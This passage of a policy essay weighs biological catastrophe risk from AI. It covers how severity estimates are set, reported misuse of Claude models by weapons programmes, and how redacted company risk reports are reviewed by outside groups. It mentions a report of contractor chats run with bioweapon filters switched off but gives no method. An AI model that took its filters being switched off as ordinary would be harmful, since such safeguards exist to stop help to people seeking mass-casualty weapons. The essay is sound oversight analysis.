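The second study has a smaller rise in probability but ten times the expected deaths, because it assumes a much deadlier epidemic than the first study's minimum. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and reached similar medians, though all were highly uncertain. The assumed severity affects the last column more than any disagreement about probability does, yet it gets much less attention in public debate.

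### Should the worst case dominate?

Some people think assessors should concentrate on rare, extreme outcomes. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million. The expected tolls are 100 and 10,000 deaths, so on this view the second scenario matters a hundred times more. It would still matter more if its chance were only 1 in 900,000. The heavy-tailed distribution of death tolls in past epidemics supports this view.

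Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar case about AI in an essay that Transformer quotes. He worries that many people might want to kill on a huge scale, and that if AI gave them an easy way, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Anthropic says it focuses on biology partly because the potential consequences are so large.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), also in this camp, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that reassuring assessments overestimate the protection provided by the commonly assumed need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. They warn that relying on this protection may create a false sense of security.

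The other camp thinks worst cases get too much weight. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, so many people already have relevant training, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". David Manheim, who runs a group that works on long-term risks, said most people don't want to commit terrorism of any kind.

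Forecasters once shared some of this scepticism. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes. Both groups thought a biological catastrophe caused by humans was less likely than one caused by AI or nuclear weapons. But the tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT came out, so most participants had probably given little thought to how chatbots might affect biological risks.

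The rarity of an attack is evidence that it is unlikely. That is a good reason to spend less money on the scenario, but not a reason to lower its severity rating, which assumes that the attack succeeds. If an assessor lowers the rating of a severe scenario because such attacks are rare, and a colleague then multiplies that rating by a low probability, they have counted the rarity twice.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, found that AI tools could help design toxins, but that the harm was unlikely to reach the scale of an epidemic because toxins can't reproduce. That reasoning is sound for toxins, although the Bhopal gas leak shows how much harm an agent can do without spreading from person to person. It offers no reassurance about transmissible agents, for which the report relied on the limits of the AI tools of the time, judging them unable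 to design a new virus.

That second judgement has held up less well than the first. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete, working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses don't infect people, and viruses that do are harder to design. Still, an assessor in 2026 shouldn't treat AI-designed viruses as impossible. The argument about toxins, by contrast, would hold however good the tools became.

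There is also more evidence now that people try to use AI for biological misuse. Earlier examples came mostly from research settings, but Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting misuse of its Claude models, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. Almost none of the cases involved its most capable models. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, described "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

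In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably have active offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. If so, the argument from rarity applies better to lone attackers than to governments, which may hold weapons for years without using them. But this evidence is mainly about intent. Anthropic's cases come from its own investigation, and when an attempt is stopped early, nobody knows how much harm it would have done.

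Each camp is right about a different decision. Extreme scenarios should strongly influence which threats are examined closely, because missing one could be disastrous and examining one takes little effort. They are a bad basis for budgets on their own, because nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, and in the example above the smaller event would be ten times more important if the second figure were right. An assessor can serve both purposes by giving a central estimate alongside the worst plausible one.

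### What to publish and what to withhold

Severity estimates can be an information hazard, because a detailed set of scenarios ranked by harm could help an attacker choose between them. NIST therefore suggests that developers publish their method and the factors they considered, but withhold detailed scenarios and estimates.

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament kept one question about engineered pathogens out of the main event because of information hazards, and asked it in a separate survey with no group discussion. This reduced the danger, but forecasters couldn't challenge one another's reasoning on a question where they had little else to rely on.

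Secrecy can also hide mistakes, because readers of a redacted estimate can't tell whether it was calculated carefully or guessed. Readers can find the doubtful vaccine figure in the NTI exercise only because the organisers published their inputs.

Companies redact reports for reasons besides safety. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that its public version leaves out information that could help attackers, proprietary company information, and preliminary analyses. Anthropic also removed an appendix from its February 2026 risk report. Unless a company gives the reason for each cut, the public can't know whether it was made to protect people or to protect the company.

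Much of what companies withhold about their chemical and biological tests isn't dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details about the tests that the others left out. If one company can safely publish a detail about how it tested a model, its competitors usually can too.

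Outside reviewers with access to the secret material can solve part of the problem. The 2008 critique is an early example. DHS checked the council's draft for security before publication, and the council still published its severe criticisms. The public learned that the assessment was unreliable, while its contents stayed secret.

SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and could read the unredacted text. The research group METR reviewed the section on AI systems automating research. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. Outside review can therefore lead a company to change its report.

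However, reviewers may not be fully independent. SecureBio licenses its tests to several AI companies and has carried out evaluation projects for them, according to Mueller and Donoughe. This experience is part of why it can judge the work, and few organisations without such ties have the expertise. But a reviewer that depends on companies for income and access has a reason to be lenient. A government body could pay reviewers instead, or at least choose them.

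Companies also largely decide when to have a review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a redacted incident, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit but had not done so. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, although outsiders examined a near-final version for some other risks.

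Webull reports that Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, and lets it divide an unredacted review among several outside reviewers. Disclosing redactions is a clear improvement. Dividing the review limits how much any one reviewer could leak, but it may leave nobody able to see whether two sections contradict each other. For example, a severity estimate might depend on a vaccine arriving within months, while another section describes the same threat as having no vaccine.

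At least one reviewer should see the whole assessment and repeat the severity calculation with their own inputs. The reviewer could then publish how far the two results differ without revealing the scenario or the agent. For example, if a company estimates 30,000 deaths and the reviewer estimates 400,000, the reviewer could report only that the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The public would then know that there is a discrepancy to explain, and the disclosure would give an attacker almost no information.
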